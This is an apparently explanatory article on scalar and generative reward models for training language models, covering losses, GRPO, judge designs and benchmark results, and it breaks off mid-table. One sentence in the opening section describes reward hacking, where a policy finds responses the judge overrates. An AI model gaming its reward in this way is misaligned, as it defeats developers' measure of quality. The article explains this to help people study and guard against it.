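# Generative and discriminative reward models: scoring, ranking and reasoning before the verdict

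## What are discriminative and generative reward models?

A reward model is trained to evaluate text written by a language model. Developers use its judgement either as the reward in further training or to choose one of several answers. A discriminative reward model, also known as a scalar model, returns a single number for a response. A generative reward model gives its judgement as text, which can be one token such as "A" or "B" or a paragraph of reasoning with a verdict at the end. Both kinds usually start from the same sort of pretrained language model, but they differ in the form of their output and in the training and computation they require.

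### Why training needs a judge

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the calendar. Developers first correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model to predict good answers token by token. This teaches the format of an answer, but each example gives only one response to imitate and doesn't show which of two passable responses is better or which kinds to avoid.

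Reinforcement learning can supply that information, provided that something grades every response the model produces. A short program can grade the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, but no program can grade a reply to someone who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. People can grade such replies, but not as fast as training produces them. The reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used 31,000 prompts, and the model wrote new responses to them during training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a model to reproduce them, and use that model to grade the remaining responses.

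### From one human choice to a reward

An annotator might compare two answers to the question "What is the capital of France?" and prefer "Paris." to "The capital of France is Lyon." The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair, the basic unit of data in this field. Either people or a language model can write the answers, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, but a person chooses between them. Annotators can also rank longer lists. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs because every two responses in a ranking form a pair. The reward-model dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

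Training then adjusts the reward model so that its judgements match the annotators' on as many pairs as possible. A scalar model has to give "Paris." a higher score than the answer about Lyon. This step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. After training, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen.

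Its main use is in reinforcement learning. The language model in training, known as the policy, samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert writes the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

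where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is there because the reward is only a proxy for what people want. A policy under enough pressure will find responses that the judge overrates, and its reward can then keep rising while its quality by a trusted standard falls. This is reward hacking.

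Best-of-N selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on these top responses, a technique called rejection sampling. A third use is evaluation, where a judge compares two finished models' answers to a set of prompts and developers rank the models by the tally of verdicts.

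### Group Relative Policy Optimization

How a score turns into a change of weights depends on the algorithm. Much of the research on reasoning judges uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced as a variant of the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO needs an extra network, usually another large language model, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell whether a response did better or worse than expected. GRPO drops that network and compares responses with each other. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ outputs, obtains a reward $r_i$ for each, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

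$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result is the output's advantage. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a group of four contains one output with reward 1 and three with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful output gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. With three successes and one failure, each success gets roughly +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. DeepSeek used groups of 64.

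Two properties of the formula matter for judges. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or doubling all of them, changes nothing, so only a judge's relative scoring of responses to the same prompt has any effect. And if all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. (The denominator is zero too, which is why *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, writes it with a small positive floor.)

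Researchers can use GRPO to train a policy, with a judge supplying the rewards, or to train a generative judge. In the second case, the sampled outputs are judgements, and the reward typically depends on whether the verdict matches the label on a preference pair.

### Three designs, one pair of answers

Most comparisons in this field involve three designs: the scalar model; the answer-only judge, which outputs its verdict immediately; and the reasoning judge, which writes a chain of thought first. Here is what each might return for the two answers about France, with numbers and wording invented for illustration.

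| Design | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | The question with "Paris."; then, in a separate pass, the question with the answer about Lyon | 3.1 for the first, −1.4 for the second |
| Answer-only judge | Instructions, the question and both answers | "A", with a probability of 0.97 |
| Reasoning judge | Instructions, the question and both answers | "The question asks for a capital. Answer A gives Paris, which is correct. Answer B names Lyon, a large city but not the capital. Better answer: A" |

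The scalar model's score of 3.1 means little until it is compared with the other score. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the gap of 4.5 between them corresponds to a 99% chance that people prefer "Paris." The answer-only judge outputs a preference token, here "A", whose probability can serve as a graded score. The reasoning judge also generates a justification. Because that text is sampled, a second run may give a different justification or even a different verdict.

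*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), draws the same distinctions under other names. It separates discriminative models from generative ones and divides the latter into "probability-based" and "critique-based" judges. It also lists the complaints about discriminative models that drew researchers towards generated judgements: a bare score comes with no explanation, fitting a new output layer may distort what the underlying model learned in pretraining, and the model's ability to write goes unused. Whether generative judges solve these problems is an empirical question.

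Discriminative and generative reward models can train on the same kind of data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) released a large set of human preference labels and used such labels to train both a scalar model and a judge that writes a critique before it gives a score.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

A pointwise judge assesses one response by itself, while a pairwise judge compares two responses and picks the better one. In the table, the scalar model is pointwise and the two generative judges are pairwise, but this is not always the case. An answer-only judge can be asked whether a single response is correct and output "Yes" or "No", and a reasoning judge can end its critique of a single response with a mark out of ten.

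Scalar models cause some confusion here because their training data come in pairs. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRAM* that the training objective is pairwise, comparing two responses, while the finished model is pointwise and can score any single response.

A pointwise score can be used directly in GRPO or best-of-N selection, but a pairwise verdict shows only which response the judge preferred, so someone has to decide how to convert it into a reward for each response. Pairwise judges also suffer from position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. Wang and colleagues deal with this by running their judge twice, with the responses swapped, and averaging the results.

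### Two meanings of "generative"

The terms "generative" and "discriminative" come from statistics, where they mean something else. A discriminative classifier learns to predict the label from the data. A generative classifier learns how the data arise under each label and then works backwards with Bayes' rule. Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, provide a current example from robot control. The ordinary approach predicts the return $z$, meaning the total future reward, from a situation $s$ and an action $a$. Theirs learns how probable the action is given each possible return, and inverts:

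$$p(z \mid s, a) \propto p(a \mid s, z)\, p(z \mid s)$$

A text judge that was generative in the statistical sense would need one model of how good responses read and another of how bad ones read, and would compare how likely each was to have produced a given response. Almost no "generative reward models" work this way. A judge trained to output "A" or "B" learns the probability of a label given the prompt and the two responses, which makes it discriminative in the statistical sense. Wang and colleagues train a judge of this type with label smoothing, which shifts a little of the target probability to the wrong token, and show algebraically that the objective equals the Bradley-Terry objective of a scalar model plus a regularising term.

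One step in their own system is closer to the older meaning of "generative". Before the model sees any preferences, it learns to write pairs of responses to a prompt. But it models responses in general, not responses of a given quality. In the literature on reward models, "generative" therefore describes only the form of the output, and textbook results about generative classifiers do not carry over to these judges.

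### A short history

Scalar models came first. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward predictor to human choices between clips of simulated agents playing Atari games. By 2019 researchers had applied the method to language models, and InstructGPT and ChatGPT made it standard in 2022. From 2023 general-purpose language models began to serve as judges with only a prompt and no special training. Lambert reproduces the prompt for MT-Bench, a test of chat models, in which the judge must give a short explanation and then a verdict of "A", "B" or a tie. The prompted judges of that year were therefore already reasoning judges in form. In 2024 several groups, including Zhang and colleagues and Mahan and colleagues, trained language models to generate judgements. In 2025 researchers turned to training judges with reinforcement learning, in systems such as DeepSeek-GRM. *HelpSteer3-Preference*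 adopted a similar method that year and reported that it failed at first, when the starting point was an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The team then switched to a model that already reasoned before answering.

### The benchmarks

Researchers compare judges mostly by benchmark accuracy, the share of test items where the judge picks the response labelled as better. Five benchmarks appear repeatedly in this research.

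RewardBench, from 2024, was the first benchmark built for reward models. Each item pairs a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The items cover everyday chat, harder chat with tempting wrong answers, safety, and reasoning.

RewardBench 2 followed in 2025 with new prompts and a harder format. In most sections, the judge must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark tests factual accuracy, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety and relevance to the question. A separate section tests whether the judge gives similar scores to equally valid answers.

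RM-Bench tests whether a judge responds to substance or to style. Its right and wrong responses may differ by a single subtle error. Each comes in several versions, from terse to long and heavily formatted, so the judge may have to compare a short correct answer with a long, formatted wrong one.

JudgeBench uses difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same model writes both responses in each pair, which keeps differences in style small. One response is correct and the other is incorrect, and the labels are based on correctness rather than taste.

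Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) combines human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, with tasks whose answers a program can check. The checkable tasks include many responses to each prompt, so PPE can also measure how well a judge performs in best-of-N selection. The paper also reports an experiment in which language models were trained on the preferences of several reward models and rated by people, to test which of the benchmark's measures had predicted those ratings.

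## How does each kind produce a score or a verdict?

A scalar model and a generative judge built from the same language model share nearly all their weights. Both convert a text into a series of vectors, one per token, and compute their output from the last vector, the hidden state $h$, which can carry information from every earlier token. The two designs differ in the output layer.

In a language model, that layer is a matrix with one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The product $u_t \cdot h$ is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

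$$p(t) = \frac{e^{u_t\cdot h}}{\sum_v e^{u_v\cdot h}}$$

A scalar model has a single vector $w$ in place of the matrix, and its score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = w\cdot h$$

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines both kinds of model this way. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and $h$ has 4,096 entries, the swap replaces about 525 million weights with 4,096. It also breaks the standard tools for language models, which index their results by token, because a scalar model's output has no tokens. For this reason, *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the internals of reward models, was written from scratch.

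### Scores and the Bradley-Terry loss

Annotators supply choices, not scores, so training needs a formula that connects the two. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive strength, $e^{r}$, and sets the chance that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ equal to $a$'s share of the combined strength. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_a}$ leaves only the difference between the scores:

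$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sigma(r_a-r_b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training searches for weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product over pairs, and its logarithm is a sum. With a minus sign, so that lower is better, each pair in which annotators preferred $a$ contributes

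$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Suppose a model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted preference probability is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If annotators had preferred the other response, the same scores would have given a loss of $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $r_a$ is $-(1-\sigma(r_a-r_b))$, which is −0.31 in this example, and the derivative with respect to $r_b$ is +0.31. A training step therefore raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one. The size of both derivatives equals the probability that the model assigned to the wrong outcome. With a gap of 4.5, as between the two answers about France, it is only 0.01, so the pair has almost no further effect on the weights.

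Only the gap enters the loss. Scores of 1001.2 and 1000.4 give the same probability and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, because the constant cancels:

$$(r_a + c) - (r_b + c) = r_a - r_b$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a piece of code therefore doesn't mean that the poem is better, and a score of 0 isn't a pass mark. The size of the gap between two responses to the same prompt does matter, because it determines the predicted probability. Doubling both scores widens the gap from 0.8 to 1.6 and raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.83. The constant doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which compares answers to a single prompt, but it matters when filtering a mixed dataset by keeping every response above a fixed score.

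Scalar models can also learn from labels on single responses. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) train their discriminative baseline on solutions marked correct or incorrect. Its score is $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a single logit, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ for a correct solution and $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$ for an incorrect one. Adding a constant to every $z$ would change this loss, so the level of the score is meaningful. A score of 0.8 estimates an 80% chance that the solution is correct, assuming that correct and incorrect solutions are equally common, as they are in the balanced training data. The estimate would be too high for a policy that rarely solves the problem.

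### Reading a reward from a token's probability

An answer-only judge keeps the vocabulary matrix, and its training is ordinary next-token prediction with a target one token long. Zhang and colleagues append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a problem and its solution, and train the model to continue with the right word. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y) & \text{if the solution is correct} \\ -\log p(\text{No} \mid x, y) & \text{if it is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

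When the judge is in use, the reward is the probability $p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)$, so the judge doesn't have to output a word. Two solutions that would both get a "Yes" can still have different rewards, say 0.97 and 0.62, and best-of-N selection needs such differences to choose between them.

Some probability always goes to tokens other than "Yes" and "No", such as a lower-case "yes" or a line break. *IPO* (2025), a paper on using language models as preference classifiers, corrects for this by dividing $p(\text{Yes})$ by $p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})$. The correction can change a ranking. If one response gets 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No", and another gets 0.55 and 0.05, the first has the higher raw probability, but the second has the higher corrected score, at 0.92 compared with 0.75.

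Developers also have to choose which function of the probability to use as the reward. Suppose a judge's corrected "Yes" probabilities for two responses are 0.9 and 0.6. The table shows three possible rewards and the preference probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for each.

| Reward | Response with $p = 0.9$ | Response with $p = 0.6$ | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
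| $\log p$ | −0.11 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ (log-odds) | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

All three put the responses in the same order, so best-of-N selection picks the same winner. But the gaps between scores differ, which affects the advantages in GRPO when a group has more than two outputs. Plain probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry formula badly because they lie between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores therefore can't exceed 1, and the predicted preference can't exceed 0.73, however sure the judge is.

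A pairwise judge receives an instruction, the prompt and both responses as one text $s$. The loss is $-\log p(\text{A} \mid s)$ when the response labelled A is better and $-\log p(\text{B} \mid s)$ when B is. The resulting probability describes a comparison, so a single response needs an opponent before it can have a reward. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues have the language model write a reference response for this purpose. Averaged over both orders, the reward is the mean of $p(\text{A})$ with the new response first and $p(\text{B})$ with it second. If these are 0.9 and 0.7, the reward is 0.8. (The paper's text calls this a log-probability, but the formula averages plain probabilities.)

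Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, a statistical test of how reward models cope with changes in wording and format, don't use a reference response. They give the two responses in a pair the rewards $\log p(\text{A})$ and $\log p(\text{B})$. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these rewards reduce to the token probability corrected for leakage:

$$\sigma\big(\log p(\text{A}) - \log p(\text{B})\big) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A})+p(\text{B})}$$

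Their prompt also allows "C" for a tie, and this calculation ignores any probability that "C" receives.

Some judges give a mark, for instance from 1 to 5. Training again uses cross-entropy, here on the token for the labelled mark. The most probable mark makes a coarse reward, because many responses will tie. The expected score uses the whole distribution by multiplying each possible mark by its probability and adding the results:

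$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k)$$

Two responses can have the same most probable mark but different expected scores. If the judge gives each a 0.6 chance of a 4, a response with a 0.3 chance of a 5 and a 0.1 chance of a 3 has an expected score of 4.2, while one with those two chances swapped has an expected score of 3.8. A "Yes" or "No" judge is the special case in which the marks are 1 and 0, so its expected score is the corrected probability of "Yes". One weakness of the loss is that it does not depend on the order of the marks. When the label is 4, it penalizes probability on a 3 as much as the same probability on a 1. Scales that go up to 10 need extra care because some models split "10" into two tokens.

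### How close is a "Yes" to a scalar score?

The corrected probability of "Yes" has a simple form. Both token probabilities have the same long sum over the vocabulary in the denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})} = \frac{e^{u_{\text{yes}}\cdot h}}{e^{u_{\text{yes}}\cdot h}+e^{u_{\text{no}}\cdot h}} = \sigma\big((u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})\cdot h\big)$$

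With $w = u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$, the expression inside the sigmoid is $w \cdot h$, the formula for a scalar model. A pointwise answer-only judge is therefore a scalar model whose head starts from pretrained weights, and its log-odds are the scalar score. If the logits are 3 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", the score is 2 and the sigmoid gives $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, whatever the other logits are. The discriminative baseline in *Generative Verifiers* also uses the language model's output matrix. Its $z$ is the logit of a special vocabulary token, so its scalar head is one row of that matrix.

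What evidence there is agrees with the algebra. Zhang and colleagues found that their answer-only verifier did about as well as the discriminative one, or slightly better. Razin and colleagues analysed how scores change during training, and compared scalar models with implicit reward models, which take the reward from the probability of the response itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

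An implicit model is also a language model whose reward is read from its token probabilities, but the tokens are those of the response, not of a verdict on it. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and scalar models on the same data, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then paraphrased or translated the test responses. The implicit models did worse on these because they relied more on the exact tokens. Training a scalar model on one response mostly affects its scores for responses with similar hidden states, even if the wording differs. The researchers extended their analysis and experiments to judges that use the probability of "Yes", and their main conclusions about scalar models also held for these judges.

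The clearest remaining difference is the starting point. A new scalar head usually starts with random weights, which in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Such a head has no information about quality, so before training it should rank responses no better than chance. The vectors for "Yes" and "No" come from pretraining, in which the model has already learned to answer questions, so a judge that uses them can be informative with a prompt alone. *IPO* relies on this when it compares language models' "Yes" probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench.

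A scalar model typically takes the hidden state $h$ at the end of the response, while an answer-only judge takes it after a question about the response. Developers can therefore change the judge's question without fitting a new head, though a judge trained on one question may answer another less well.

The two kinds of model often use different losses and labels too, but the architecture doesn't require this. Most scalar models learn from preference pairs, yet the scalar baseline in *Generative Verifiers* learned from solutions labeled correct or incorrect. A "Yes" judge could also learn from pairs if its log-odds were used in the Bradley-Terry loss. The vocabulary matrix does make it convenient to train on text at the same time. *Generative Verifiers* adds the ordinary next-token loss on correct solutions, with an adjustable weight, so that one model learns both to solve problems and to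 check solutions.

Pairwise judging changes more. The same algebra gives $\sigma((u_{\text{A}}-u_{\text{B}})\cdot h)$, but $h$ now comes from a text that contains both responses. A standard scalar model scores each response without access to the other, then subtracts the scores. A pairwise judge can compare the third step of one solution with the third step of the other before producing a number. But it is less consistent. With separate scores, swapping the responses always reverses the predicted preference, and the scores of several responses always form a single order. A pairwise judge guarantees neither, so it can show position bias or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

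The loss keeps its Bradley-Terry form. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the logit for the labelled token and the logit for the other one, the label-smoothed loss of Wang and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\Delta$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the amount of smoothing. This is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 1-\epsilon$. With their setting of 0.1, the best gap is about 2.2, and training stops rewarding confidence beyond 90%. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the model can always reduce it by becoming more certain about pairs that it already gets right.

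A scalar model can also read several responses together. *You Only Judge Once* describes one that takes them in a single input, with separators between them. A small two-layer network converts the hidden state at the end of each response to a score, and training uses cross-entropy on which response is best. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The model attends only to earlier text, so the last response's score can draw on all the others, while the first response's score depends only on that response and the prompt.

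### When a justification comes first

A reasoning judge computes its verdict with the same output layer, but $h$ differs because the text before the verdict now includes a justification. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem about a man who cancels a $60 cable package. He subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month and to two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution under review priced the bundle at $8, as if the two services together normally cost $10, and concluded that he saves $42. The bundle in fact costs $16, and he saves $34. The discriminative verifier gave the solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier worked out the price of the bundle, marked the step as incorrect and ended with "No", giving a score of 0.0015. Once the text included the correct price, the hidden state before the verdict could reflect it. This is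 a single example that the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence of how often reasoning helps.

Preference data normally record which response people preferred and don't contain the justification that the judge samples, so in statistical terms it is an unobserved (or latent) variable. The probability of a verdict $v$ is a sum over every justification $c$ that the judge could have written:

$$p(v \mid x, y) = \sum_c p(c \mid x, y)\; p(v \mid x, y, c)$$

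Nobody can compute this sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ possible texts of 200 tokens. Running the judge once draws a single $c$ and returns the verdict probability for that $c$. This probability equals the sum on average but can be far from it in any one run.

Suppose that 70% of a judge's justifications find the error in a solution and lead to a "Yes" probability of 0.02, while the other 30% miss it and lead to 0.95. The weighted average is $0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.30$. A single run returns either 0.02 or 0.95, so averaging several runs gives a closer estimate. The standard deviation is 0.43 for one run and about 0.08 for the mean of 32, the number that Zhang and colleagues use by default. They call this majority voting, although the formula averages probabilities rather than counting votes. Scores from a single run also tend to have little gradation,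 because the verdict's probability is often close to 0 or 1 once the justification has been written.

A reasoning judge also may not end its text with a usable verdict. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in two steps. The judge first writes its reasoning about a response. The system then appends a question such as "Is this response good?" and reads off the probability of "Yes" without generating more text.

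### Why verdict labels make training harder

When the training data include justifications, training is again next-token prediction, on the justification and the verdict together. Good justifications are hard to get. For their maths data, Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write justifications and discarded those that ended in the wrong verdict. This filter alone is weak, since a guess between "Yes" and "No" passes it half the time. They therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution, which made errors easier to find. They left this solution out of the input when they trained the verifier.

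Most preference data come with a verdict label and no justification, so the natural objective is the logarithm of the sum above, evaluated at the labelled verdict. Replacing the sum with one sample biases the result downward. In the example with the faulty solution, the right verdict, "No", has a true probability of 0.70, whose logarithm is −0.36. The logarithm from a single run is −0.02 when the judge finds the error and −3.00 when it misses it, which averages to −0.91. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so researchers can use the average of the logarithms as a lower bound on the objective and train the judge to raise it.

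This approach fails for a pointwise reasoning judge trained on preference pairs. Feng and colleagues write the chance that the preferred response $y^+$ beats the rejected response $y^-$ as

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the "Yes" probabilities of the two responses, each averaged over all possible justifications. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log p$ as the score, but it is now a ratio of averages, and averaging the ratio over individual runs gives something else. If $p^-$ is always 0.1 and the runs for the preferred response return 0.9 or 0.1 equally often, the correct value is $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$. The average of the single-run ratios, 0.9 and 0.5, is 0.70. Jensen's inequality no longer gives a lower bound either, because the logarithm of the denominator enters with a minus sign and the inequality there points the other way.

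Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient directly instead:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\left(\nabla \log p^+ - \nabla \log p^-\right)$$

The fraction in front is the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome, the same quantity that was 0.31 in the scalar example. The paper's formula for estimating it has $p^+$ in the numerator, apparently a misprint. Inside the brackets, each sampled justification is weighted in proportion to the "Yes" probability it led to. If four justifications for the preferred response lead to 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their weights are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. For the rejected response, the same kind of weighting determines how strongly training discourages each justification.

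Accuracy depends heavily on the fraction. Feng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without it and tested both versions on held-out pairs. With the fraction, accuracy was 70.5% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 61.4% on instruction-following and 81.6% on mathematics. Without it, accuracy fell to 59.1%, 58.5% and 62.1%, all below the 69.2%, 58.7% and 77.2% of an ordinary scalar model. The full method's lead over the scalar model is clearest in mathematics. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the lead is 1.3 points on a test of 1,000 pairs, or about one standard error.

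A better gradient doesn't add information to the label, though. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a judge's output as the probability of the critique times the probability of the verdict given that critique, and point out that the label directly supervises only the verdict. With two possible verdicts, a worthless critique ends in the right one about half the time. Suppose half of a judge's critiques are sound and always lead to the right verdict, while the other half are worthless and lead to a guess. Then 75% of its verdicts are right, and a third of those follow a worthless critique. A reward for correct verdicts reinforces those worthless critiques as strongly as the sound ones, and GRPO spreads the reward evenly over every token in them.

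A maths problem with a numerical answer has much less of this noise, because faulty working rarely produces the right number. Wang and colleagues note that developers often drop multiple-choice questions from maths training data, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. A pairwise comparison can't be rewritten that way. They instead reward critiques that make the same main points as a human critique, which requires people to write critiques for at least part of the data.

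## Which kind ranks responses more accurately?

Neither kind is more accurate on every test. When researchers train both on the same preferences, the scalar model usually matches or slightly beats the generative judge on new pairs from the same source. On pairs from other sources, the generative judge often does better, and several papers conclude that generative models generalise better. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the generative judge usually has another advantage, such as reading both responses together, learning from written rationales, voting over many runs or starting from a stronger language model.

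### Same preferences, different judges

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of a Bradley-Terry scalar model, an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge. All started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The reasoning judge learned from justifications it had written itself. Training made the justifications that led to the labelled verdict more likely relative to those that led to the wrong one.

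The scalar model, the answer-only judge and the reasoning judge all scored between 73% and 74% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, whose items come from other sources, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the answer-only judge scored 78.9%, and the scalar model scored lower than both.

A second experiment trained the models on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems in maths, code and logic. The scalar model ranked about 94% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 90.2% for the reasoning judge. But on the reasoning category of RewardBench, the scalar model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, while the answer-only judge scored 70.8% and the reasoning judge 87.2%. The original Llama model, prompted to reason but not trained as a judge, scored 76.6%, so training on this narrow dataset had made the scalar model and the answer-only judge less accurate in this category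 than the original model.

A score below chance means that the model learned a cue that favours the wrong response on the new data. That cue could be formatting. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that the correct maths answers in RewardBench appear in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones follow the heading "# Answer". A judge that had learned to prefer a particular format could get such items systematically wrong. Most same-data comparisons use RewardBench as their unfamiliar test, so some of the measured difference in generalisation may be a difference in sensitivity to such artefacts.

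*GRAM*, by Wang and colleagues, uses two base models and a larger dataset of 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. Its generative baseline is an answer-only judge. The familiar test is 1,000 held-out pairs, and the unfamiliar tests are RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Judge | 8B: familiar | 8B: RewardBench | 8B: HHH | 3B: familiar | 3B: RewardBench | 3B: HHH |
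|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Scalar with an added text-generation loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Answer-only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Answer-only with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 66.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy in the familiar columns has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the plain scalar model's leads there of 2.5 and 3.0 points are only weak evidence. Its deficit of about 6 points on RewardBench is much more certain, since that benchmark has some 3,000 items and the deficit appears with both base models. On HHH-Alignment the deficit is 4.3 points at 8B but only 1.1 at 3B. *RRC* (2026) also reports that, of the judges built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the generative one ranked responses better after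 training on the same labelled pairs.

The second row of the table shows results for models that kept training on text during preference training. This is meant to limit the damage that a new output layer is said to do to what the language model learned in pretraining. At 8B, it closed 3.3 points of the 5.9-point gap with the answer-only judge on RewardBench, and nearly all of the gap on HHH-Alignment. At 3B, it lowered every score. Damage to the language model may therefore explain some of the gap, but the evidence is inconsistent.

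Wang and colleagues used the same 400,000 pairs, with the labels removed, for GRAM's first stage, in which it learns to write responses. The fairest baseline is the answer-only judge with label smoothing, because GRAM also uses label smoothing. Compared with that baseline, the first stage adds 4.4 points on RewardBench at 8B and 4.6 at 3B.

The content of the unlabelled text also matters. In a summarisation test, a judge trained on 5,000 labelled pairs with no first stage scored 56.5%. Adding a first stage on 100,000 general response pairs raised the score to 71.6%, or to 67.4% when Wang and colleagues removed everything related to summarisation. Using 100,000 pairs of summaries instead raised it to 74.7%. The first stage doesn't require a generative verdict, since developers could also use it before fitting a scalar head. The comparison doesn't include a scalar model trained this way, so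 GRAM's full 11-point lead over the plain scalar model overstates how much the form of the output contributes.

### Where the scalar model does better

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained several reward model designs from Google's Gemma 2 27B, keeping the data and settings as similar as the designs allowed. BTRM-27B is a Bradley-Terry scalar model. PairRM-27B is also scalar but takes two responses as input. GRM-27B is a reasoning judge that writes its own criteria and a critique, then scores each response from 1 to 10.

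| Benchmark | BTRM | PairRM | GRM, one run | GRM, vote of 32 | GRM, filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 87.1 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
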